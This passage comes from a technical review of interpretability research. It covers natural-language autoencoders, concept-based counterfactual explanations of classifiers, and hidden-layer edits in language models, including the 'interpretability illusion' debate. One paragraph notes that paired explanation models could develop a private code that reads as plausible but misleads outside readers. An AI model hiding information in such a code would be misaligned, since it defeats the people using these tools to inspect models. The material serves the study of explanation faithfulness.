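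The lens would be less useful for an image classifier, whose only output words are its class labels. It might show that an activation favours "car", but it could not produce "hubcap" unless "hubcap" were a class.

### Models that describe activations in sentences

A dictionary feature usually gets a short label, and a list of labels cannot show whether the car or the building is the red one. Full sentences can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models for this. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation:

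text = V(h)
ĥ = R(text)

As in a sparse autoencoder, the aim is to make ĥ as similar as possible to h, but a written description replaces the list of strengths. Training rewards the two models for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions are poor at first and become more informative as reconstruction improves. Pan, Karvonen, Huang and their colleagues had already built models that describe activations. According to Neuronpedia (2026), a site where researchers share such tools, the main difference is that the new method trains two models together, mostly without supervision.

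Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information. If the activation represents a hubcap and the text does not mention or imply one, the reconstructor will probably get that part wrong. Reconstruction is a weaker test of whether each statement is true, because the reconstructor may ignore a false detail. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. If the verbaliser always wrote "Paris" for a hubcap and the reconstructor learned this code, reconstruction could be perfect and the description would still mislead any other reader.

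*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that descriptions can contain false statements and depend on which layer one examines. It recommends checking even recurring themes independently before relying on them.

Researchers can test a single phrase by deleting it and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. This shows whether the phrase carries information about the activation, but a code word would also pass. A reconstructor that had no part in the training would make a private code easier to detect, but neither test would show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers can edit the description, turn the edited text back into an activation and put it into the network. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's researchers changed the model's outputs with such edits in specific examples. If replacing "hubcap" with "window" makes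 the network answer "building" instead of "car", that is causal evidence for that phrase on that input, but not for the rest of the description.

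## Counterfactual explanations stated in hidden-layer concepts

Browne and Swift asked for more than a name for a direction. In their invented sentence about neuron 41435, they also claim that a higher activation would have changed the network's answer to "car". Testing such a claim requires changing the activation and checking the network's new answer. Researchers have done this with concept directions, dictionary features and networks whose units are named from the start. Some read the new answer directly from the edited activation, while others first turn the edit into a picture that people can look at.

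### A bank of concepts for explaining mistakes

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) used concept directions to find out why a classifier had misclassified a particular photograph. They began with 170 concepts, including objects such as mirrors, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blurriness. For each concept, they trained a concept activation vector, as Kim and colleagues had done, in the second-to-last layer of ResNet18, normally using 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. Two concepts failed an accuracy check on new images, which left a bank of 168.

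For a misclassified photograph with activation vector h and correct label y, a program then looks for one weight per concept:

minimise L(g(h + Σ wᵢdᵢcᵢ), y) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β‖w‖

Here g is the rest of the network, L measures how wrong its answer is, and cᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of concept i. The amount of a concept in an image is the signed distance from the image's activation vector to the boundary of the concept's linear classifier, negative on the side where the concept is absent. dᵢ is the largest amount of concept i in the example images, so a weight of 1 for redness adds as much redness as the reddest example contains. The last two terms keep the weights small and most of them at or near zero. The formula has the same penalty form that Wachter and colleagues used for loans, with amounts of concepts in place of income.

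The program also limits each weight. It cannot add a concept that is already in the photograph or remove one that is absent. An absent concept can rise only to the largest amount in the examples, so if m is its current amount,

wᵢ ≤ (dᵢ − m) / dᵢ

If the most striped example has an amount of 4 and the photograph has −1, the limit is 5/4 = 1.25, because a weight of 1.25 adds 1.25 × 4 = 5 and raises the amount from −1 to 4. After each step of the search, the program cuts back any weight that has passed its limit. Processing one photograph takes less than 0.3 seconds on a single processor.

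In the main example, a network had labelled a zebra "African hunting dog". The program gave a large positive weight to stripes and negative weights to polka dots and a concept for dogs. This means the network would have been more likely to answer "zebra" if it had detected more stripes and fewer polka dots.

To check such answers, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers with known faults. Each learned to recognise five kinds of animal, but in training one of the five always appeared with a particular cue, such as dogs always in snow. They then collected 50 misclassified photographs of that animal without the cue. The correct explanation for these errors is the missing cue, and the table shows how often the cue was among the three highest-scoring concepts.

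| Method | Planted cue in the top three | Median rank of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 1.85 |
| Same method, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method | 73% | 4.63 |
| Full method on a network without the planted cue | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

The fourth row, which matters most, uses the same photographs and bank of concepts but a network that never learned the false connection. It shows that the explanations depend on the network, not only on what is missing from the pictures. The gap between the first two rows is small, so the joint search adds little here. It helps more when a classifier has learned two cues. Abid and colleagues trained one on pictures of dogs with either water or a bed. When a dog was already in water, testing one concept at a time still suggested adding water, whereas the limits lowered that concept's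 score.

The concept bank included all the planted cues. When the researchers removed a cue, the program chose concepts that resemble it or often occur with it. Such answers can be useful hints, but a user could not tell them from correct explanations. Similarly, a direction meant to represent hubcaps may actually represent roads.

Two tests on medical images show the same difficulty. A classifier for a lung condition was trained only on X-rays taken from the front or back. For 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side, the program always gave "lateral view" the largest negative weight. The training data for a classifier of skin conditions included 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. For 23 of the 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin, the program put dark skin among the three main concepts to remove. Both explanations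 agree with what the researchers knew about the training data, and clinicians found them plausible. But someone who knew only the training data could have guessed them, and showing that the angle caused the errors would require frontal X-rays of the same patients.

These counterfactuals also change an activation vector, which people can't view as they would an image. When the program adds the concept "stripes" to an activation, there may be no striped photograph that would produce the resulting vector.

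### Networks that compute concepts first

An engineer who designs the network can avoid the search for concept directions. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. People choose the concepts in advance and label them in the training images.

Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a knee X-ray and two concepts, "narrow joint space" and "bone spurs". Suppose the second stage computes

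score = 0.8 × (narrow joint space) + 0.3 × (bone spurs)

and answers "grade 2 arthritis" if the score is above 0.5 and "grade 1" otherwise. With both signs present the score is 1.1. Without bone spurs it is 0.8, so the answer is still grade 2, but without the narrow joint space it is 0.3 and the answer becomes grade 1. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would have answered "grade 1" if it had not registered a narrow joint space, and a doctor can confirm it by switching that concept off.

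Trying every combination of concepts is feasible with two concepts but impossible with hundreds. Dominici and colleagues therefore train an additional part of the network that receives the current concepts, the current class and the desired class, and proposes a similar list of concepts that should give the desired class. They report that their networks classify birds, handwritten digits and drawings of shapes about as accurately as ordinary networks do. Training the additional part together with the classifier also made the classifier rely on fewer concepts and respond more strongly when someone changed one. As with adversarial training, the explanation applies only to the new network, not to one already in use.

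Even in such a network, a unit labelled "hubcap" may encode information about more than hubcaps, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network has to distinguish cars from vans and "hubcap" is its only concept. Both kinds of vehicle have hubcaps, so knowing whether a hubcap is present does not help. But the first stage usually passes on a probability rather than a yes or no. If it is trained to help predict the final label as well as to detect the concept, it can learn to output 0.95 for cars and 0.85 for vans, for instance by using their height. Both values correctly indicate a hubcap, and the second stage can tell the vehicles apart by checking whether the value is above 0.9. The statement "the network would have answered 'van' if its hubcap activation had been 0.85" is then true, but anyone who takes it to be about hubcaps will misunderstand the network.

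Rounding each concept to yes or no prevents leakage through intermediate values. But if there are too few concepts for the task, accuracy will fall, and a first stage trained with strong emphasis on predicting the label may start giving false yes-or-no values that improve the prediction. One can look for leakage by comparing vehicles that differ in height but have the same hubcaps. If the value of the hubcap concept changes with height, its name is incomplete. Concept names chosen before training therefore need the same checks as names assigned afterwards.

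### From an edited concept to an edited picture

The method DiDAE, short for disentangled diffusion autoencoder, combines a dictionary of directions with an image generator, so that a change to one concept becomes visible. Bender and colleagues produce a counterfactual in five steps:

1. A fixed encoder, such as the part of CLIP that processes images, turns the photograph into an activation vector z.
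2. A dictionary expresses z as a sum of directions, each with a coefficient.
3. The program changes one coefficient from cₖ to cₖ′ and moves z along the corresponding direction vₖ: z′ = z + (cₖ′ − cₖ)vₖ
4. A diffusion model draws a picture from z′. It also receives a noise code made from the original photograph, which preserves details that z leaves open, such as pose and layout.
5. The classifier under study labels the new picture, and the encoder processes it again. The edit counts as verified only if the label has changed and the coefficient has moved in the intended direction.

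The program needs to know which way to move the coefficient and how far. For the direction it uses a linear stand-in for the classifier, P(z) = w·z + b, which Bender and colleagues fit to the classifier's scores. For the distance it goes to the highest or lowest value of that coefficient in a set of real images. The step that would bring the stand-in exactly to its decision boundary is

δ = −P(z) / (w·vₖ)

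If P(z) = 1.2 and w·vₖ = −0.4, the coefficient would have to rise by 3. If the coefficient is now 1 and its highest value in real images is 5, the program may raise it by up to 4, which is enough. If the highest value is 3, the program may raise it by only 2, which is too little. When Bender and colleagues search a whole dictionary, the program skips such cases without drawing the picture.

Going to the end of the range no longer gives the smallest change, but the program is fast because it needs no gradients or repeated search. It made about 48 counterfactuals per second for the computer-drawn squares, whereas SCE, the smooth counterfactual explorer, made about 0.02.

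DiDAE can also identify which of thousands of dictionary features a classifier depends on. It fits the linear stand-in with an L1 penalty, which gives most features zero weight. It then tries to change the classifier's answer by editing each remaining feature, and ranks these features by their number of verified edits.

Verification makes a large difference. In one test, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on photographs in which only the fireboats had water jets. The linear stand-in predicted that changing the water-jet feature would alter the answer for 444 photographs. The real classifier changed its answer for 109 of the resulting pictures, and 92 passed both checks. For a feature automatically named "hertfordshire", the stand-in predicted 309 changes, the second-highest number, but only four survived verification. A ranking based on edited activations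 alone would have put this feature near the top.

### Freight cars and railway tracks

For the classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, the feature with the most verified edits was automatically named "bin". "Tracks" came second with 40 verified edits, followed by graffiti, a shortcut that earlier researchers had reported for freight cars. The pictures before and after each edit showed what the names left out. Changing "bin" or "travelling" altered the body of the railway car, so both features are legitimate evidence for the class, although their names don't suggest this. Increasing "tracks", which represents the view down the rails, often removed the train altogether, and the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car".

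This comes close to the sentence that Browne and Swift had in mind: "If the picture had shown more of a view down the tracks, the classifier would have answered 'freight car'." Someone picked the concept from a learned dictionary, the real classifier's label did change, and the pictures show what the concept means. However, Bender and colleagues acknowledge that these edits often rearrange the whole scene instead of adding rails. If the edit also removes the train, the new label does not depend only on the tracks.

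They also used the result to repair the classifier. The first author looked at the pairs and marked "tracks" as a shortcut. The program then added edited pictures to the training data with their original labels, so the classifier would learn to ignore the tracks. Accuracy averaged over four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

That is weak evidence for the repair. Of the photographs with tracks, the original classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so classifying one more of those freight cars correctly raises the average by 0.9 percentage points, about as much as the whole improvement. The fireboat result is more convincing: the repair raised accuracy on pictures without a water jet, where the shortcut does the most harm, from 93.4% to 98.1%. But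 the researchers had planted that shortcut themselves using the water-jet feature, so they were testing the procedure on a shortcut they already knew about.

### Whose concepts they are

In the railway example, the feature "tracks" comes from a dictionary built on the activations of CLIP, which the picture generator also uses. The classifier never computes this feature, because it is a linear classifier on the activations of DINOv3, a network trained on images alone. Strictly speaking, "had the network registered more of 'tracks'" is therefore a statement about CLIP. The experiment shows that a classifier built on DINOv3 labels a picture differently when the picture has more of something CLIP represents.

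This is still a faithful counterfactual in the sense of the loan sentence, because the real classifier labelled the new picture, but it is not evidence that DINOv3 has a direction for tracks. To meet Harding's standard, researchers would have to find information about tracks in DINOv3's own activations and show that the classifier uses it. They could start by running the pairs of pictures through DINOv3 and looking for the direction in which its activations differ.

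An explanation that uses another network's concepts can also miss features, just as one that relies on a generator misses a scanner's trace if the generator cannot reproduce it. If DINOv3 responds to a texture that CLIP does not, the ranking cannot include that texture.

Other researchers work without the explained model's hidden layers. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder directly on time series and use only the outputs of the model they want to explain. They measure a concept's effect as the average change in the output when they change the concept, and prove that their estimates rank the concepts' effects correctly if the errors are small enough. For example, if the true effects of two concepts are 0.5 and 0.3 and each estimate is off by less than 0.1, the first concept will still have the larger estimate. This proof covers how the model's output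 responds to the concepts and doesn't show that the model represents them internally.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, let people supply the concepts together with a causal model of how they influence each other. This matters because concepts in the world rarely change alone. If a photograph had shown an older man, his hair might also have been grey. DiDAE's edit moves a single coefficient, whereas a causal model would change the hair along with the age. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency, which they write as

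P(label would be B if the concept were set to 1 | the concept is 0 and the label is not B)

Suppose the concept is grey hair. If adding it changes the classifier's answer from "young" to "old" for 60 out of 100 faces without grey hair, the probability that grey hair would change the answer is 0.6, and an explanation for someone in that group should use "would probably have" instead of "would have". This number depends on the causal model, and Bjøru and colleagues stress that readers must share the assumptions behind the explanation.

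If the classifier is a linear layer on top of the encoder that the dictionary describes, the problem of borrowed concepts does not arise, because the edited coefficient belongs to the activations on which the decision depends. Retraining with the counterfactuals also worked better in this case. In the blond hair test, it removed 70.6% of such a classifier's errors, compared with 32.7% for a separate ResNet-18.

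### How often a single concept is enough

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with SCE on the squares, blond hair and tumour tasks. In the table, "transfer" is the share of successful edits that also change the prediction of a newly trained copy of the classifier. "Variety" is higher when two counterfactuals for the same picture change different things.

| Task | Gain, DiDAE / SCE | Transfer, DiDAE / SCE | Variety, DiDAE / SCE |
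|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 77.0 / 90.6 | 84.3 / 93.4 | 66.1 / 73.3 |
| Blond hair | 35.5 / 23.4 | 82.7 / 96.5 | 71.8 / 22.8 |
| Tumours | 35.0 / 22.2 | 61.7 / 78.9 | 7.9 / 0.0 |

DiDAE does best on blond hair, where the two concepts (hair colour and apparent sex) affect the same face and SCE cannot separate them by blocking parts of the image. Its lead on tumours is uncertain because its gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once. The comparison of variety on faces also gives DiDAE an advantage, because the researchers fitted its dictionary to the same human labels they used to measure variety.

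People supplied the concepts for the squares and faces. The face dictionary contained only two edited directions, one for blond hair and one for male faces, so its good result is little evidence of how well unlabelled dictionaries would work. The tumour test used a sparse autoencoder instead, but only the two of its 1,024 features that mattered most to the classifier.

The face classifier that DiDAE explained had learned from photographs in which blond hair and apparent sex nearly always went together, and it relied on both. When DiDAE edited a man's picture to make his hair blond, the hair usually did look blond, but his face still counted against the label "blond", and the label changed only about half the time. About 59% of the faces had a counterfactual that changed the answers of both the classifier and its copy. DiDAE failed on the rest, and for many of them there may be no true statement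 of the form "had the hair been blond, the answer would have changed", because the decision rested on two concepts together. Bender and colleagues therefore also allow edits that lower one feature and raise another in the same step.

A concept can also be spread over several directions. One could try to repair a classifier by deleting the misleading concept's direction from the activations. When Bender and colleagues tried this on blond hair with a linear classifier on CLIP, the gain was 22.6%, compared with 70.6% from retraining on edited pictures. They conclude that the network stores the concept redundantly, so the classifier can still use other traces of it after one direction is deleted. The same redundancy could make an explanation misleading. If lowering one "hubcap" feature does not change the answer, the network may still be relying on hubcaps through another feature.

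### Editing cancer tissue

In histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope, the relevant pattern can cover a whole slide, which is far too large to generate as a single image. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) divide each slide into small tiles. A fixed encoder turns each tile into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the classifier combines these vectors into one prediction for the slide. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the encoder's vectors for 141 million tiles. The concepts therefore come from activations that the classifier depends on, unlike in the railway example.

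To explain why a classifier labelled a slide normal, for instance, Qin and colleagues choose the feature most strongly associated with "tumour". They shift the activations of the tiles that the classifier weights most heavily, generate new tissue with a diffusion model, and blend it with the neighbouring tiles. They then run the classifier on the result.

In one region of a kidney slide, Qin and colleagues raised the average activation of the target feature from 0 to 2.29 over 16 tiles, and the probability of "tumour" rose from 0.021 to 0.999. This has the same form as the hubcap sentence, with real numbers, but the edit also changed other features. Changing a single feature had often damaged the image or caused unintended changes elsewhere, so they shifted the whole list of features towards a prototype, a typical pattern of activations for tissue that shows the concept. The explanation is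 therefore better put as "if this tissue had looked like typical tissue with concept C" than as a change in one feature.

The amount of tissue they had to edit varied greatly. For colon cancer, the average probability of "tumour" approached 1 after they had edited about 6% of the tiles. When they tried to make head-and-neck tumours look as if a papillomavirus had caused them, the probability passed 0.5 only after they had edited half of the tiles, and it reached just 0.7 with every tile edited. No small change in the chosen concept explains the classifier's answer to that second question.

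### Swapping concepts in language models

With a language model, nobody needs to draw a picture, because researchers can edit an activation and read the text that follows. A common way to do this is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of the activation on one input with the same part from another input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write it as

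ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D) A(h₁) + D A(h₂))

Here h₁ is the activation to be edited and h₂ supplies the replacement. A maps an activation to new coordinates in which one block of numbers represents the concept. D keeps that block and sets everything else to zero, while I − D sets the block to zero and keeps the rest. A⁻¹ converts the result back into ordinary activations.

Suppose a layer has two units whose sum represents a U.S. state and whose difference represents everything else, so A(h) = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), where the subscripts now number the units. A prompt about Dallas gives the activation (3, 1), which A maps to the coordinates (4, 2). A prompt about Oakland gives the activation (1, 5), which A maps to (6, −4). Replacing only the first Dallas coordinate with the one from Oakland gives (6, 2), and translating back gives the activation (4, 2), because 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2. The edited activation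 has California's value for the state and keeps everything else from the Dallas prompt. Copying the value of either unit from the Oakland activation would have changed both coordinates.

In practice no one knows A in advance, so researchers learn it with distributed alignment search. They write down a simple hypothesis, such as "the model finds the state and then looks up its capital", and use it to predict the answer after each exchange. They then train A, keeping the model's weights fixed, so that the model's answers match these predictions. Finally, they measure the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

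Anthropic (2025) studied how its Claude models do things that nobody programmed directly. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it appeared to identify Texas first and then combine "Texas" with a feature for saying a capital, which led to "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Another edit made the model complete "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

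The Texas experiment closely matches the sentence "had the network registered concept C, it would have answered B". Neither "Texas" nor "California" appears in the prompt, so the hidden-layer edit tests whether the model works out the state as an intermediate step. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt also changes the answer, but this could happen even if the model had memorised a capital for each city.

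The specific answer is also good evidence. If an edit merely damages a classifier with two classes, the label can only switch to the other class, so a changed label may mean very little. A damaged language model could output almost anything, so it is unlikely to produce the capital of the exact state that the researchers inserted. Still, one prompt shows only that such an explanation can be correct, not how often it is. The experiment also required people to decide which features to group as "Texas". And it shows that the inserted features can lead to "Sacramento", but the model may not ordinarily reach that answer this way, particularly if the edit creates activations that never occur on real text.

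### Tests on people

Few researchers have tested whether these explanations help people. Abid and colleagues and Bender and colleagues both leave user studies to future work.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made artificial images in which they controlled how strongly each attribute influenced a classifier, then asked 240 participants which attributes were relevant. Participants who saw only example images with the classifier's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations and about as well as those who received counterfactual images, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Bender and colleagues report a similar outcome from studies of heat maps that mark the important parts of an image. These helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the most similar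 training examples did.

The concepts in Sixt and colleagues' study came from an older method, so the result does not show that a picture with one edited dictionary feature would do equally badly. But it sets a sensible standard: an explanation that needs a dictionary or generator should teach users more than they can learn by comparing a few dozen photographs and their labels.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) report two studies in which people made their own counterfactuals by altering images that a classifier had got wrong. The researchers compared these with counterfactuals produced by computer methods. People made larger, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class, rather than looking for the smallest change.

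This fits Miller's finding that people select the causes that matter to them, and it favours methods such as SCALE that move towards a prototype. But it conflicts with the definition of a counterfactual explanation as the nearest alternative. A typical six differs from a misread six in several ways, some of which may not have contributed to the mistake. An engineer who wants to know what misled the classifier therefore needs the smaller edit, although someone who wants to know what a six looks like will prefer the larger one.

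In the most recent test, by Qin and colleagues, six pathologists assessed 30 cases, two pathologists per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated the tissue in SCALE's images as more plausible than the tissue from two simpler versions, one that changed a single feature and one that generated each part of the image independently. In 58, they thought the edited image was closer to the target class than the original was.

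The pathologists thus recognised the change that the method was supposed to make. Qin and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the counterfactuals as evidence about the classifier, but pathologists would recognise a realistic tumour even if the classifier had responded to some other part of the edit. In a test closer to Sixt and colleagues', pathologists would see several of these edits and then predict how the classifier will label new slides, including some that it mislabels.

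## How edits to hidden layers can mislead

Experiments such as the Texas edit test an explanation by changing an activation and running the rest of the network on the result. The minimal-change search that gives adversarial examples in pixel space can go wrong in the same way here. For an activation vector h, the problem becomes

minimise d(h, h′) subject to g(h′) = y′

where g is the part of the network after the layer. Nothing in the formula requires the change from h to h′ to mean anything.

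In Browne and Swift's invented network, a hubcap neuron has an activation of 0.32 on a picture labelled "building". Suppose the layer has 400 other units, and the score for "car" over "building" gives the hubcap unit a weight of 1 and each other unit a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the score is 0.55 short of the boundary, raising the hubcap unit alone to 0.87 closes the gap. The smallest L2 change instead moves every unit in proportion to its weight. The squared weights add up to 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5, so the hubcap unit rises by only 0.55 / 5 = 0.11 and each other unit moves by 0.011. Together, the other units contribute 400 × 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.44, or 80% of the change in the score, so the label switches to "car" mostly because of units other than the hubcap unit.

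Letting only the hubcap unit change gives an explanation that reads as a clear sentence. But the edited vector combines a hubcap activation of 0.87 with 400 activations from a picture of a building, and perhaps no photograph produces that combination.

### Activations that no input produces

Grant and colleagues call such vectors divergent and prove that exchanging parts of activations can easily create them. Suppose a layer has two units, and the real activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. An edit that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

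√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The edited point is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates occurs in a real activation. A more general proof shows that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex regions where such an exchange always produces a point inside the region.

Both DiDAE and the concept bank of Abid and colleagues limit their edits by keeping each concept within its own observed range. Together, these ranges form a box around the data, but the corners of the box may be empty, so an edit can stay within the limits and still land far from any data. The corners are 1.41r from the centre if the data fill a disc of radius r, and 10r from it if they fill a ball of that radius in 100 dimensions.

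To see whether divergence occurs in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three kinds of intervention in large language models:

- adding the difference between two groups' average activations
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions
- exchanging parts of activations through an alignment learned by distributed alignment search

One study compared the vectors produced by three interventions with real activations, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. All three interventions produced vectors further from real activations than one set of real activations is from another. The autoencoder shifted the activations just by reconstructing them, even though no feature had been edited.

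### Harmless and pernicious shifts

A divergent activation does not necessarily invalidate an experiment. Suppose the next layer depends only on the sum of two units. Adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other may produce a vector unlike any real one, but it leaves the sum, and therefore the next layer's output, unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless, but only for claims about what the later layers do as a whole. It would still mislead someone who wanted to know what one of the two units contributes.

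A shift is pernicious if it activates a pathway that real inputs leave unused and so undermines the conclusion. Their example is a small network that receives four numbers and computes

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three results add up to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of input. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B activation should change the answer to "A".

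| Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works entirely through u₃, which is zero for every real input. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that this edit had supplied what normally makes an input an A.

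Because of an unused pathway, an edit can also pass a test in one set of contexts and have an unexpected effect in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing the context. The edited B of the first kind still gives "A" in many contexts, but it gives "C" when the context number is between 0.75 and 1.25, where none of the four real activations would.

### Training edits to resemble real activations

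Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy adds a penalty to distributed alignment search. For each exchange, they find real activations that already have the intended combination of concept values and average them to get a target h*. The search then minimises

ordinary loss + ε × (½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*))

where ĥ is the edited activation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty pulls ĥ towards the target in both position and direction, and ε sets its strength.

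In a language model with about 7 billion weights, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers also trained a small classifier on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. For this classifier, using a version of the penalty by itself, restricted to the meaningful dimensions, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

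The penalty treats all divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller shifts can still activate unused pathways. Averages can also be poor targets. In their four-number example, the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores zero, so the network does not classify it as A.

### The dormant direction

An edit can activate an unused pathway even when it swaps only the component along one direction between two real activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also equals x but has no effect on the output, and the second has a weight of 2 in the output but is zero for every input.

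Suppose researchers run the network on 1, but replace the activation's component along one direction with its value from a run on 5. The direction, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), weights the first two units equally. The activations for 1 and 5 are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the edit changes the first to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The edit uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, and leaves the third unit, which normally carries the number, unchanged.

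Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model normally completes with "Mary". An earlier study had found that the model uses the order of the two names to do this, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that part that represents the order, exchanging activations between sentences that differ only in which name comes first. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, which is a running total of the layers' outputs.

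The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's average preference for the correct name. A figure of 100% means the average fell to zero, and a negative figure means it grew.

| What the researchers exchanged | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

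In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the edit's effect. Exchanging the entire activation, which includes all the layer's information about the order of the names, slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so the part removed was the part that cannot influence three attention heads known to fetch the name. There, all three edits (to the full direction, to the direction without that part, and to the entire activation) had similar effects, and further tests supported the view that the model uses this direction.

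The researchers also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. An edit that changes the output is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer has learned the concept.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test for illusions to the copying network's third unit, which carries the real signal. The part of this unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging activations along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the network's true pathway.

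The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving that vector at its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' test exchanges everything along the vector's direction, which is equivalent to rescaling the vector to length one, and the output is then 5 again. Rescaling therefore weakens the objection, although a footnote in the reply says it would strengthen it. But with rescaling, the illusory direction also passes the test. The output depends on only one direction in this layer, (0, 2, 1), and the relevant part of both vectors lies along it, so the copying network cannot show whether the test separates real pathways from illusory ones.

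Independently of this example, Wu and colleagues argue that real activations may vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents a concept faithfully can have a part with no effect on the output. They conclude that finding such a part does not discredit a direction.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because editing along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a task, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

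Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Such evidence may be useful to someone who wants to know what a network could be made to do, but a counterfactual explanation of an actual decision has to identify what the network relied on. The result for the whole feed-forward activation is the best evidence against the learned direction here, because it does not depend on how one divides the direction into parts.

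### A part with more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make this comparison in many models. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, exchanging a direction d of length one changes the score by

(w·d)(Δ·d)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the score. Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Exchanging the whole activation changes the score by 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by about 1.21, because the direction at right angles to it, which stays behind, would have lowered the score by 0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole exchange has no effect and the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. The first two units of the copying network, taken without the third, show this pattern.

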